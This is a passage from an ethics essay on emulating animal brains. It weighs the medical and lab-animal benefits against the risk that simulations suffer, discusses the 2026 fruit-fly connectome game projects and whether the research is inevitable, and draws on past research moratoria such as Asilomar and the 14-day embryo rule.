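Schons quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." But being able to create something doesn't mean you understand it. A team could tune millions of values until an emulated mouse behaved correctly and still not know why it worked. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of brain activity often don't settle these values, so two emulations could match the same recordings and work differently inside. An emulated mouse would be much easier to experiment on than a living one, but scientists would still have to work out why it behaves as it does.

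### Treating disease

The potential medical benefits are greater but less certain. The Allen Institute thinks a digital brain could help researchers understand Alzheimer's disease, addiction, psychiatric disorders and ALS, a fatal disease of the motor neurons. Researchers could also use one to test drugs. For example, a neurologist might alter the ion channels in an emulated brain as an epilepsy drug would, and see whether the seizures stop. Researchers could try dangerous doses without harming patients, and could rule out an ineffective drug in an afternoon instead of after years of trials.

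The Allen Institute describes all this as a possibility, and the obstacles are large. Most drugs act on particular molecules, such as receptors and ion channels, but the electron microscope images behind most connectomes show little about which of these a neuron has. Alzheimer's develops over years, and simulating ten years of it at the speed of the Fudan simulation of a human-sized brain would take 1,200 years. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would represent a generic brain rather than any particular patient's.

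A model for testing drugs also has to reproduce the causes of the brain's behavior, not just the behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. Similarly, a model that only copies how brains have behaved so far may fail to predict how one will respond to a new drug, so testing new drugs may require something close to an emulation. Functionalists would also consider an emulation the kind of model most likely to feel. The medical value and the moral risk therefore tend to rise together, although researchers could study some problems, such as how a seizure spreads through the cortex, with only part of a brain.

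Even a small chance of finding a treatment could have a large expected benefit. Suppose a brain disease affects a million people at any time, and emulating mice gives a 1% chance of finding a cure five years sooner. The expected benefit is 50,000 years of human life without the disease. A million painful one-minute runs would add up to 1.9 years of mouse pain, even if the emulated mice certainly felt it. Anyone who accepts painful medical research on living mice should find it hard to object to these runs.

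The 1% is invented, though, and nobody has a record of past successes from which to estimate the real figure. That figure should also include only the chance that emulation adds to neurologists' other work. But because there are so many patients, someone who wants a moratorium on medical as well as moral grounds would have to show that this extra chance is tiny.

### Replacing laboratory animals

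In 2015, IEET described a perfect copy of an animal in a computer as "the ideal lab animal". European rules on animal research have three aims, known as the 3Rs: replacement (using a method that involves no live animals), reduction (using fewer animals for the same purpose) and refinement (causing them less pain or distress). The UK government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025) notes that British law already allows researchers to use animals only where no validated alternative exists.

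An emulated mouse isn't a live animal, so under the legal definition using one would count as replacement even if it could suffer. If the emulation might feel something, refinement may be a better description, because using it in place of a living mouse is more like switching to a simpler animal than to a test tube. The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) treats switching to a species with a potentially lower capacity for pain as a kind of refinement.

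Millions of animals are at stake. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) counts 7.97 million animals used for the first time in laboratories in the EU and Norway in 2023, 9.6% fewer than in 2018. EARA's *The 2023 EU figures on the number of animals used in research* puts the EU's share at 6.42 million. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) counts 2.54 million procedures, of which 1.32 million were experiments and the rest were for breeding genetically altered animals. *Good news*, from the campaign group Humane World for Animals, puts the worldwide total at 190 million animals a year.

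Emulated brains could replace only some of these animals, because an emulated nervous system can't be used to test whether a drug damages the liver or a vaccine produces immunity. In the EU and Norway, basic research on the nervous system accounted for about 633,000 uses of animals in 2023, and research on human nervous and mental disorders for another 239,000. Together these make up 11% of all uses, a rough upper limit on what brain emulation could replace there. But the European Commission classes the suffering as severe in 13.9% of the uses for basic nervous system research, compared with 8.7% of uses overall.

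Today's simulations hardly affect these totals. The British figures include only vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, so replacing every laboratory fly in the country with a computer model would not change them.

Regulators are moving away from animal tests without waiting for emulation. In September 2026 the FDA (2026), which regulates medicines in the United States, announced a rule replacing the term "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests". The rule makes clear that drug developers can use human cells, miniature organs on chips or computer models where appropriate, but it doesn't ban animal studies. On the same day the NIH (2026), the main American funder of medical research, announced its "biggest push yet" beyond animal models. The European Commission has a roadmap for gradually replacing all animal testing for chemical safety.

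Some scientists think governments are cutting animal tests too fast. The British government wants to reduce the use of dogs and primates in tests of human medicines by at least 35% by 2030. In Times Higher Education's *Rapid reduction in animal tests ‘push too hard’, scientists warn* (2025), academics call the targets unrealistic and arbitrary. Campaigners worry instead that animal use may not fall. Rise for Animals' *NIH Is Investing in NAMs, But Will Animals Be Spared?* (2026) warns that nobody will know whether the new methods reduce the number of animals in American laboratories unless those animals are counted.

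If other alternatives to animal experiments keep improving, there will be fewer animals left for emulation to spare. But the UK government acknowledges that current alternatives can't model a whole organism. A chip with liver cells on it can show that a drug is poisonous but not that it makes a mouse anxious, which an emulation with a good virtual body might show.

### When does a simulated mouse reduce suffering?

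Suppose a laboratory can answer a question with 100 live mice or with 10,000 runs of an emulated mouse. If the emulation feels anything, each run hurts as much as the experiment would hurt a living mouse. If the laboratory thinks there is a 1% chance that it does, the expected suffering from the runs equals 100 live experiments, the same as using the mice. Below 1%, the emulation is the kinder choice, and above 1% the live mice are. Assuming that living mice certainly feel pain, the general rule is

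break-even chance = live mice spared / (simulated runs × pain per run)

where pain per run is a fraction of the pain of the live experiment.

| Simulated runs | Live mice spared | Pain per run | Break-even chance that the emulation feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Same as live | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | Same as live | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Same as live | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | One tenth | 10% |
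| 1,000,000 | 100 | Same as live | 0.01% |

If one run replaces one mouse, using the emulation is never worse than using the mouse, even for someone who is almost certain that the emulation feels. But runs are cheap, so a laboratory would be tempted to do far more of them. It might learn more from the extra runs than it could from 100 mice, a benefit not included in the calculation.

If a faithful emulation of a mouse has a 40% chance of feeling, sparing one live mouse offsets the expected suffering from only two and a half runs. If a crude simulation has one chance in 100,000, the expected suffering from 10,000 runs is a tenth of that from one live experiment, but the simulation is also much less likely to give an answer that can replace the mice. In the forced swim test, which researchers have used to study depression, they put a mouse in water too deep to stand in, with no way to escape.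 An emulation that could replace that mouse might need to have whatever state makes the living mouse give up.

Emulation could still reduce the pain per run. To record from deep inside a living brain, researchers usually have to operate on the animal, then keep it in a cage until they kill it. In an emulation, they could read every neuron without surgery and run only the few minutes they wanted to study. If that removed nine tenths of the suffering, the break-even chance for 10,000 runs would rise from 1% to 10%.

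Averages also don't show how bad a mistake could be. At the 1% break-even point, there is a 99% chance that the laboratory spares 100 mice without causing any suffering, and a 1% chance that it causes 100 times as much suffering as it prevents. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcome should insist that its probability be well below break-even.

Building the emulation also uses animals. In a talk covered by Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, Sandberg noted that developing simulations good enough to replace animal tests will probably require animal tests. Researchers have to record from living brains, often while switching neurons on and off, and then kill the animals to map their wiring. Schons reports that one collaboration needed hundreds of attempts to record and scan a single larval zebrafish. According to Inverse, Sandberg expects developers to start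 with animals such as pond snails and fruit flies, then move on to mice.

Developers would use most of these animals while building the emulation, which could then spare others for years. Suppose they use 5,000 mice to build it, and each project that uses it spares 100 mice. The first 50 projects would only offset the mice used to build it. After 200 projects, the emulation would have spared 20,000 mice, or 15,000 after subtracting the 5,000. If each project took 10,000 runs, there would be two million runs in total, and subtracting those 5,000 mice would lower the break-even chance from 1% to 0.75%. An emulation that few laboratories adopted would use more animals than it spared, even if it felt nothing. But some of the animals used to build an emulation would be used even if everyone refrained from emulation, because neuroscientists already record and map brains for other reasons.

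### Knowledge and freedom of inquiry

Many scientists would want to know how brains work even if no patient or animal ever benefited. If a machine could supply every cure neuroscience could ever produce, without anyone learning how a brain works, most people would be delighted, but many would feel that something was missing. If they are right, knowledge is worth having for its own sake, and we would lose some of it by refraining from these simulations.

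It's harder to say how much pain the search for knowledge could justify. Few people think scientists may hurt someone without consent to satisfy their curiosity, however interesting the result. The rules for animals are looser. In Britain, 54% of experimental procedures on animals in 2025 were for basic research, which the Home Office defines as research that expands knowledge of living things and their environment. Britain therefore allows some animal pain for the sake of knowledge, though the Home Office classes only 1.3% of experiments as severe. But people usually defend basic research by pointing to the medicines that eventually come from it, which doesn't show that knowledge alone would justify the pain.

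Delay also does less harm to basic research than to medicine. If nobody learns in 2040 how a mouse stores fear, somebody can still learn it in 2060. The delay is a loss to people who would have liked to know, and it holds up later discoveries. But someone who dies of a brain disease in 2045 gets nothing from a cure in 2060, and nobody can undo pain that a simulated mouse has already felt. Curiosity is therefore a weaker reason than medicine for going ahead before anyone understands the risks.

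Freedom of inquiry is a separate argument, because it concerns what others may stop a scientist from doing. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, and there are good reasons to do so. Governments are bad at predicting which research will matter, and they have sometimes suppressed findings that embarrassed them.

Freedom of research covers asking questions, forming views and publishing results, but it has never covered every method. Doctors may not injure patients to study pain. In 2002 Germany added animal protection to its constitution, which let courts weigh it against the constitutional guarantee of free research. If an emulated mouse can suffer, it's hard to see why freedom of research should protect hurting it any more than hurting a living mouse.

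Emulation may be the only way to settle some questions, including whether an emulation is conscious, so a ban could prevent scientists from ever settling them. But psychologists already leave some questions about child development unanswered because only a cruel experiment could answer them.

Freedom of inquiry matters more when the chance of suffering is tiny. Anyone who wants to stop a researcher from mapping a connectome or running today's fly model should have to give a better reason than the lack of proof that the model feels nothing. But freedom of inquiry is an argument only against coercion, so a scientist who has every right to run a simulation can still decide that it would be wrong.

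### Simulated lives worth living

In the Scientific American article *We Shouldn’t Try to Make Conscious Software—Until We Should*, cognitive scientist Jim Davies argues that people should probably avoid making conscious software, partly because they might then be obliged to keep every copy running. But he also imagines a future computer that could be happier than a euphoric human while using no more energy than a light bulb. On some ethical views, the best thing humanity could do would be to make as many of these machines as possible, perhaps eventually out of all the matter it could reach, and refusing to build them would be an enormous loss.

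The usual reply is that nobody has a duty to create happy lives. A couple who decide not to have a child haven't wronged that child, because no child exists. But if they knowingly have a child who will live in constant agony, that child has a complaint against them.

Refraining could give up something good even if it does nobody an injustice. If everyone freely decided to have no more children, nobody would be wronged by not existing, yet many people think the end of humanity would be a terrible loss. Perhaps creating a good life can be valuable without being required, like planting a wood that strangers will enjoy.

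A strong duty to create happy lives would also have odd consequences for living animals. Laboratories could breed many more mice and keep them in comfort, but hardly anyone thinks they are obliged to. Emulation might make happy mice much cheaper to create, but the lower cost wouldn't make creating them a duty.

It's also unclear how much good copying would do. *Replication Ethics* (2017) links how much several emulations of one brain matter morally to how much people value diversity when they compare populations. Someone who values diversity might prefer 1,000 different mice enjoying a meadow to 1,000 copies of one mouse enjoying it. But if the thousandth happy copy matters little, it's hard to explain why the thousandth suffering copy should matter much more, and few people who worry about simulated suffering would want to give up the view that it does.

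Possible pleasure should be discounted for uncertainty just as possible pain is. If there is a 5% chance that an emulated mouse feels anything, 1,000 happy days for it have the expected value of 50 certain ones. Today's fly model has no lasting wants to satisfy, so running millions of copies in ideal conditions would probably do no good.

Most laboratories wouldn't be trying to create happy lives. A team that studies depression, for example, needs a miserable mouse, and the value of happy simulated mice is no reason to create a miserable one.

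## Whether curiosity makes the work inevitable

Someone who decides that the risks of emulating a mouse outweigh these benefits may still hear that the decision is pointless, because curious people will do it whatever ethicists think. This inevitability argument runs three claims together:

1. Somebody will do the work.
2. If one person, laboratory or country refrains, that makes no difference.
3. So nobody is obliged to refrain.

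Even if somebody is bound to emulate a mouse eventually, one laboratory's refusal could delay it by ten years, or leave it to people who treat the mouse worse. And even if refusing would change nothing, the laboratory might still be obliged to refuse, just as you shouldn't join a crowd that is looting a shop, even if the crowd will empty the shelves without you.

It also matters which work people have in mind. Attaching a fly model to a video game takes far less money and skill than emulating a mouse, and neither commits anyone to running painful experiments. The fly model is a good recent example for people who think simulation is unstoppable, but it represents only the cheapest kind of work.

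### Flies in video games

On 3 September 2026, a group led by the Janelia Research Campus, Google Research and laboratories in Cambridge released the wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system for anyone to download. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

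Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, posted a video of a fly tumbling around a glass room in the building game Minecraft, steered by a simulation of every neuron on the map. Gizmodo (2026) reported that on 6 September Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, announced that he was training the fly brain to play the shooting game Doom, and that the next day another developer, Jessica Paquette, posted a video of it playing Super Mario 64, with Mario jumping about and repeatedly bumping into walls. Gizmodo also reported that someone else had it playing Beat Saber, a game about slicing blocks in time to music. 虎嗅网's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), a Chinese account of the craze, lists other projects in which the fly brain parks a car, carves kebab meat and posts on LinkedIn. By the end of the month there were hundreds of these projects.

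Curiosity was only part of the motive. According to Mineault, people were also competing for attention on social media, and some launched joke cryptocurrencies.

Artificial intelligence made it much easier to join in. Smith credited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with helping to build the Minecraft version, and Paquette wrote that the same family of models had produced all of the Mario code. A map of the female fly's brain had been public since 2024, so better coding tools probably contributed to the burst of activity, along with the new data.

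Hobbyists could also copy one another. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (12 September 2026) documents a home-built system that took its neuron settings from Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model and its timing scheme from Wormuth's Doom project. It simulates a fly's whole nervous system on a single gaming graphics card, at about one and a half times the speed of a living fly's. It could run for a day, simulating about 35 hours of fly time, without anyone outside the house knowing.

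新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), another Chinese report, contrasts ten years of mapping with two days of programming. The programming attached a game to a simple model of a brain that other people had spent a decade mapping, so the report goes too far in concluding that whole-brain emulation is coming within reach of individuals.

### Was anyone hurting the fly?

The Doom project came closest to doing something that could have hurt a simulated fly. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and software translates the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells called PPL101. Cells of this type help living flies learn to avoid a smell that came with an electric shock. Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026) quotes PC Gamer, which reported that the fly was on round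 6,385 and still "not very good". If that signal hurt, one hobbyist had probably hurt the simulated fly thousands of times in less than a week.

Some people were uneasy, and one Reddit user suggested that the hobbyists were torturing the fly. Mineault replied that "virtual fly brains are not conscious" and that there was no fly "Torment Nexus", internet slang for a horror that a writer imagined as a warning and someone else then built.

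Most of Mineault's reasons concern what the programs actually did. The Beat Saber fly had trained on replays of one song. It couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw, so it was closer to repeating a memorised routine than to reacting to blocks. In other projects, developers attached a flexible network to the connectome and trained that network to play. Such a network can learn to produce good behaviour from almost any input, as with the worm brain that walked in a fly's body. Other developers trained the connectome itself by backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to an error. After enough adjustment, the connection strengths are no longer the fly's, and a random network might have learned the game too. Mineault says the connectome is "beside the point" in both cases.

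Getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into movement by itself is still a research problem. *Fly Rig Anatomy* came closer than most projects. A webcam serves as the fly's eyes, and the fly's leg neurons drive a small walking machine. Sensors on the machine send signals about its movements back to the neurons for balance and leg position, feedback that the Doom and Mario projects lacked. But the program converts the combined firing of the leg neurons on each side into a motor speed, so the fly's nervous system doesn't control the legs step by step.

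These points show that the videos aren't evidence of a mind. They don't quite show that the flies felt nothing, because a creature can play Beat Saber badly and still feel pain. A better reason to think they felt nothing is that the hobbyists were mostly running the kind of simplified model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, which has no hunger, hormones or sense of itself. Wormuth added a sort of punishment by stimulating two cells, but that isn't pain unless the rest of the system treats it as something bad to escape, and there was little sign of that after more than 6,000 rounds. Mineault is more certain than anyone can be without an accepted theory of consciousness, but is very probably right that no fly was suffering.

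### Queasy, but against stopping

Matt Webb, who writes the blog Interconnected, found the fruit fly simulation upsetting and tried to work out why. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026), he admits to "moral queasiness", though he thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient.

Webb traces the feeling partly to the connectome's origin in a living animal, suspecting that a pattern of neurons captures something essential about that animal. Webb also traces it to what the connectome might eventually lead to, speculating that a sentient machine could grow from a small starting network based on a brain that already works, such as a fly's.

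Webb is bothered that people aren't taking these simulations seriously, and asks how people who treat a copy of a fly's brain as a toy will treat a copy of a cat's or a human baby's. Webb would like people to start practising respect and gratitude towards simulated animals, even in very small ways. But Webb thinks it would be "absurd and inconsistent" to stop simulating them, since people have bred and etherised millions of living flies for serious and frivolous purposes.

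This is a good reply to anyone who accepts experiments on living flies but objects to the Doom fly, though it won't persuade someone who objects to both. It also fails for mammals, because no ethics committee would let anyone wire a living mouse into Doom as a joke.

Webb's reason for carrying on is that the games are harmless if the fly feels nothing. That would be true even if everyone could agree to stop, so people who defend today's fly models don't need to argue that somebody else would run them anyway.

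The slope from flies to babies looks less steep to me than the other risk in Webb's story would suggest.

Millions of people shoot characters in video games without becoming crueller to their neighbours. The habit of publishing a nervous system for anyone to use is more likely to carry over from one animal to the next. Publishing a fly's nervous system did no harm, but a laboratory that published a mouse emulation could not withdraw it.

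### "Must" and "will"

Professional scientists have argued more forcefully than the hobbyists for continuing. *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* is a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk by a researcher who is trying to simulate the worm *C. elegans*. It opens by calling a near-perfect simulation of the human brain "the next phase in human evolution" and presents the worm as the place to start.

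The claim that the work can now be done rests on better tools. When earlier projects stalled, researchers typically measured a neuron's electrical properties by attaching an electrode to it, and a skilled person could manage about three neurons at once. Researchers can now engineer worms whose neurons glow when they fire, and film them with microscopes that light up a whole slice of tissue at a time. The plan is to record thousands of worms this way, then use machine learning to find equations that describe every neuron and connection. The essay is a little optimistic about progress so far, since the best recordings still cover only about half of the worm's neurons.

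Anyone who wants to simulate a mouse or a human has to begin with a smaller animal. Light penetrates only about 0.75 millimetres into brain tissue, so nobody can film a whole mouse brain at work. Worms, flies and larval zebrafish have brains small enough to film. Researchers could use them to learn how to predict a neuron's activity from its structure, and then apply the method to brains that are too big to film.

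The claim that researchers must emulate small animals before they can emulate a mouse describes how to reach that goal, but gives no reason to pursue it. Someone who thinks nobody should emulate a mouse can accept the claim in full. They might find it useful, because they would know to watch the work on small animals for signs of progress. That wouldn't mean they should try to stop the worm research, since a team with a perfect worm emulation would still have to map a mouse, and people could decide not to take that step.

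The "will" is a forecast, and similar forecasts have a poor record. The essay itself gives the history:

- In 1991 two researchers modelled how the worm moves. Later in the decade two teams published more ambitious plans, and neither project got off the ground.
- In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University released a simulated worm that responded to pokes on the head and did little else. Its makers had used machine learning to choose values that gave the right response.
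- In 2010 an engineer tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. This led to OpenWorm, a volunteer project that still exists but has made little progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the brain.
- In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was working on a rival project at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012.

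The people involved were curious and no ethicist stopped them, but they lacked data. The same was true of the Human Brain Project, which received about a billion euros from the European Union in 2013 to simulate the human brain and didn't succeed. Curiosity has kept people trying for decades, but it hasn't been enough to produce an emulation of even the simplest brain.

This history offers only mild comfort to people who hope that nobody will ever emulate a mouse. A problem that went unsolved for 25 years because the instruments didn't exist may be solved once they do, and some people kept trying despite the failures. It seems likely that somebody will emulate a worm, and fairly likely that somebody will eventually emulate a mouse if nobody organises to prevent it. But that could happen in 2035 or in 2075, and the choices of a few people could account for much of the difference.

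### Fewer than 500 people

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. It adds that "every individual contributor's presence or absence can profoundly shape the field's trajectory." If this is true, it contradicts the claim that one person's restraint makes no difference.

There are reasons to discount the figure of 500. It is a rough estimate, and in the next sentence the writers say they hope to attract new talent, so they had a motive to tell readers that each of them would matter. The figure also leaves out most of the people the field depends on, such as microscope makers, chip designers and neuroscientists who map brains with no interest in emulating them. If all 500 resigned tomorrow, these people would keep improving the tools, and a new group could start later from a better position.

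Still, 500 is a small number for a field with such expensive ambitions. Only a few institutions, including Google, have the microscopes, staff and patience to collect the data. In *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is*, Google scientists Januszewski and Jain (2026) mention continuing efforts to map whole vertebrate brains. A decision by Google or Janelia not to work on mice could plausibly delay the field by years.

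The same goes for a country. The United States is home to Janelia, Google, the Allen Institute and Eon, so if it held back, the world would lose a large part of its capacity for this work, but not all of it. Researchers in China and Japan have already run very large brain simulations, and some American scientists might move abroad.

The expense nearly disappears once the data are public. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that detailed images of a whole mouse brain would take up about half an exabyte, enough to fill 500,000 one-terabyte hard drives. A running model of that brain would need only one or two terabytes of memory. Someone could keep a copy at home, although running it would take more computing power than most people own.

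So it is misleading to ask whether simulation as a whole is inevitable. It helps to split it into three stages:

| Stage | Who can do it | Does one refusal matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the data | A few institutions, over years | Often, because there are few substitutes |
| Building the first working model from public data | Many teams, and sometimes hobbyists | Rarely, because somebody else soon will |
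| Running the model | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Usually, because each run adds to the total |

The last row may look surprising, since nobody at this stage can control what others do, but "someone else will do it" is an excuse only for things that need doing once. If Smith hadn't put the male fly in Minecraft on 5 September, somebody else would probably have done so within the week. But if you download the mouse and put it through a painful hour for fun, that hour adds to any pain strangers cause by running it on other computers. If you don't run it, nobody will run it an extra time to make up for you. A laboratory that wants to answer a scientific question is in between, because another laboratory might run the same experiment if it doesn't, but may not if the results are already public.

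The link between these stages is a choice to release the data. To play Super Mario 64 with the fly brain, users have to supply their own copy of the game, and Webb notes the irony that Nintendo has more rights over Mario than the fly has over its connectome. People pirate Nintendo's games despite those rights, and some would get around conditions on a mouse emulation too. But the conditions would probably reduce the number of people running it, which matters if every run might cause pain.

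### If I don't, someone else will

Suppose a researcher really is replaceable. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case like this in 1973. George, a chemist with a young family and no job, is offered a post at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes these weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to a man without his scruples, who will probably do the work with more enthusiasm.

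If only outcomes count, George should apparently take the job, because it feeds his family and slows the research down. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's actions as no more his concern than the other man's. In Williams's view, people have a special responsibility for their own actions, and George can't escape it by pointing to someone worse.

Someone invited to join a mouse emulation project is in a similar position. Judged by outcomes alone, the decision depends on how likely a replacement is and how that person would behave:

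expected harm prevented by refusing = harm you would cause − (chance of a replacement × harm the replacement would cause)

Suppose your work would cause 100 hours of pain in emulated mice. If there is a 60% chance that someone else would take your place and cause the same amount, refusing prevents 40 expected hours. If that person would instead cause 150 hours through carelessness, refusing prevents only 10. If the careless person is certain to replace you, refusing adds 50 hours.

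In a field of fewer than 500 people, a researcher is often less likely to be fully replaced than it seems. Somebody else may well take the job, but a qualified person usually has to leave another post to do so, and the field as a whole still has one person fewer even though the project is fully staffed. This is less true if the replacement comes from outside the field, and hiring from outside becomes easier as AI systems take over more of the programming.

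Scientists sometimes have good reason to stay on a project because a careless person would do the work worse. A scientist who insists on virtual painkillers, stops runs when the mouse is in distress and argues against releasing the file could prevent a lot of suffering. But almost everyone thinks they are more careful than their likely replacement. The reason is convincing only if they can name what they would do differently and their employer would let them do it.

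Even when refusing prevents nothing, taking part may be wrong because it makes you complicit. If ten people push an occupied car off a cliff when nine would be enough, each of them can truthfully say that the car would have gone over anyway. If that excused any of them, it would excuse all ten, and nobody would be to blame for the death. Most people conclude that it isn't an excuse, and that helping with a serious wrong is wrong even if the help wasn't needed.

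People who judge actions only by their results can resist this. They might say that the ten are to blame as a group, or that people who join in such things tend to do harm on other occasions, while denying that the tenth person's push made anything worse. In their view, a researcher who truly makes no difference has no duty to refuse. Whether "it makes no difference" implies "I needn't refrain" therefore depends on a long-running dispute in ethics, which facts about brains or computers won't settle.

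Complicity also comes in degrees, depending on how much someone contributes, whether they could foresee the harm and whether they intended it. A technician who cuts a virtual nerve in an emulated mouse, knowing that the mouse may feel it, is directly involved. Someone who mapped a fly in 2026 to find out how male and female brains differ is hardly responsible if another team uses the same methods to hurt an emulated mouse in 2046. Complicity also requires a wrong, so if the Doom fly felt nothing, the people who mapped it, modelled it and made it play did nothing to it that needs excusing.

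### What a delay is worth

Refusing may also delay the work, even if somebody else eventually finishes it. Suppose that a team could emulate a mouse in 2036, that researchers will learn how to prevent suffering in emulations by 2040, and that until then emulations would experience ten million minutes of pain a year, or 40 million in total. If a few key people refuse and the emulation arrives in 2037 instead, the total falls to 30 million. The one-year delay prevents ten million minutes of pain, or about 19 years.

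Delaying the work helps only if researchers find ways to protect emulated animals before it begins. If they can learn how to prevent suffering in emulated mice only by studying emulated mice, which is close to Sandberg's view, then starting a year later would delay that knowledge by a year and may prevent no suffering. Computers will also be cheaper by then, so laboratories could start with more copies. Patients who might have benefited from the research would wait longer for treatment.

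A delay is therefore most useful when people spend it on work that doesn't need the emulation, such as studying pain in living animals, agreeing on rules for releasing files, or testing painkillers on partial models that are unlikely to feel anything. A researcher who leaves the field and does none of this may still slow its progress, but is relying on others to use the time.

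## When scientists have held back, and when they have not

Biologists have argued over forbidden experiments since the 1970s, and they have sometimes waited, though often for reasons that apply only partly to simulated organisms. Their record is a good test of the claim that curiosity always wins, which matters because a delay is useful only if curious people are willing to wait.

### The recombinant DNA pause

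In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed joining DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and putting the result into bacteria. A colleague who feared that the bacteria might spread harmful genes phoned to dissuade him, and Berg dropped the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to put foreign genes into bacteria, which revived the worry. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with this technique, known as recombinant DNA. They were especially worried about bacteria with new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance.

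Scientists faced no penalty for ignoring the letter, which called for a pause only until an international conference could assess the hazards. About 150 people met for that purpose in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. They decided that the research should go ahead under strict safety rules. An NIH committee adopted their draft as interim rules the day the conference ended, and full guidelines followed in June 1976. The pause lasted seven months if it ended with the conference, or two years if it ended with the full guidelines.

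Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that the moratorium was "universally observed". Berg is hardly a neutral judge, but Cook-Deegan, who wrote *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for an American bioethics commission in 1997, knew of no breach either. In WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, Capron, a participant, recalls that people at Asilomar were mostly excited about doing the work. They had the tools to do it but waited, which shows that scientists can hold back even when they are curious.

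They had good reasons to wait, though. If the bacteria were dangerous, the people handling them would be among the first to fall ill. They also expected the pause to be temporary. Berg thinks the participants preferred inconvenient rules of their own to rules that others might write for them. Outside rules were a realistic prospect, since Congress considered sixteen bills on the subject over the next few years.

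Researchers broke the later guidelines at least twice. In one case, in January 1977, Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, started cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria. An NIH committee had approved the plasmid, but the NIH's director had not yet certified it. According to Cook-Deegan, Ullrich misunderstood the rule at first and learned on 4 February that the plasmid was uncertified, but did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which turned out to be less safe than the first. His laboratory's directors announced the success in May without mentioning the first attempt, and a reporter exposed it in September.

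The other breach was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had told both that he would not use it. His university's ethics board rejected the experiment the day after he finished. When an NIH ethicist asked him about the rumours, Cline denied everything. The Los Angeles Times reported the story in October, and he lost several grants and his post as head of department.

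Even so, most scientists followed the guidelines, including privately funded ones who didn't have to. The authorities relaxed the rules as the evidence of safety grew. By 2004, Berg could cite hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health.

### Human cloning

The announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997 made it seem possible to clone a person. Cook-Deegan, writing that year, saw no compelling reason to clone anyone, and suggested that the main purpose of a moratorium might be "to thwart an egocentric billionaire".

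Many countries have since outlawed reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person. Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United States has never passed a federal ban, but some states have banned it. In December 2002 a company called Clonaid, founded by members of a UFO religion, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced any evidence. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a human clone exists.

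Law and conscience are only part of the reason this restriction has held for so long. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a doctor who cloned humans with that success rate would cause many failed pregnancies and perhaps some very sick children. Infertile couples could use IVF instead. Biologists could clone animals or make stem cells from cloned human embryos without starting a pregnancy, and cloning a baby would have taught them little more.

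### The 14-day limit on human embryos

Some restrictions last because nobody is able to break them. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed barring researchers from keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament made this law in 1990, with an earlier limit for any embryo that develops its primitive streak, the first visible sign of a body axis, before day 14. Warnock wanted a line that was easy to check, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14".

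Other countries copied the limit, but it has constrained scientists for only about ten of its 36 years. For most of its history, nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than about seven days, as Greely (2022) points out in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*. Researchers did not report growing embryos for 12 or 13 days until 2016, and they stopped before the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, notes that laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it.

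Pressure to loosen the 14-day limit on human embryo research began almost as soon as it constrained anyone's work. In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed the limit in its guidelines, as reported in Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021). Britain's embryo regulator, the HFEA, has recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended 30 days, under strict conditions. British law still sets the limit at 14 days.

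The case for extending the 14-day limit on embryo research rests mainly on what researchers could now learn about miscarriage, IVF and developmental disorders. Nobody has shown that a 15-day embryo has less moral importance than Warnock's committee thought.

Something similar could easily happen with emulated mice. If neuroscientists agreed today never to run one, they would give up nothing they can do now. The agreement would first be tested when a working emulation was ready and a team studying epilepsy wanted to use it.

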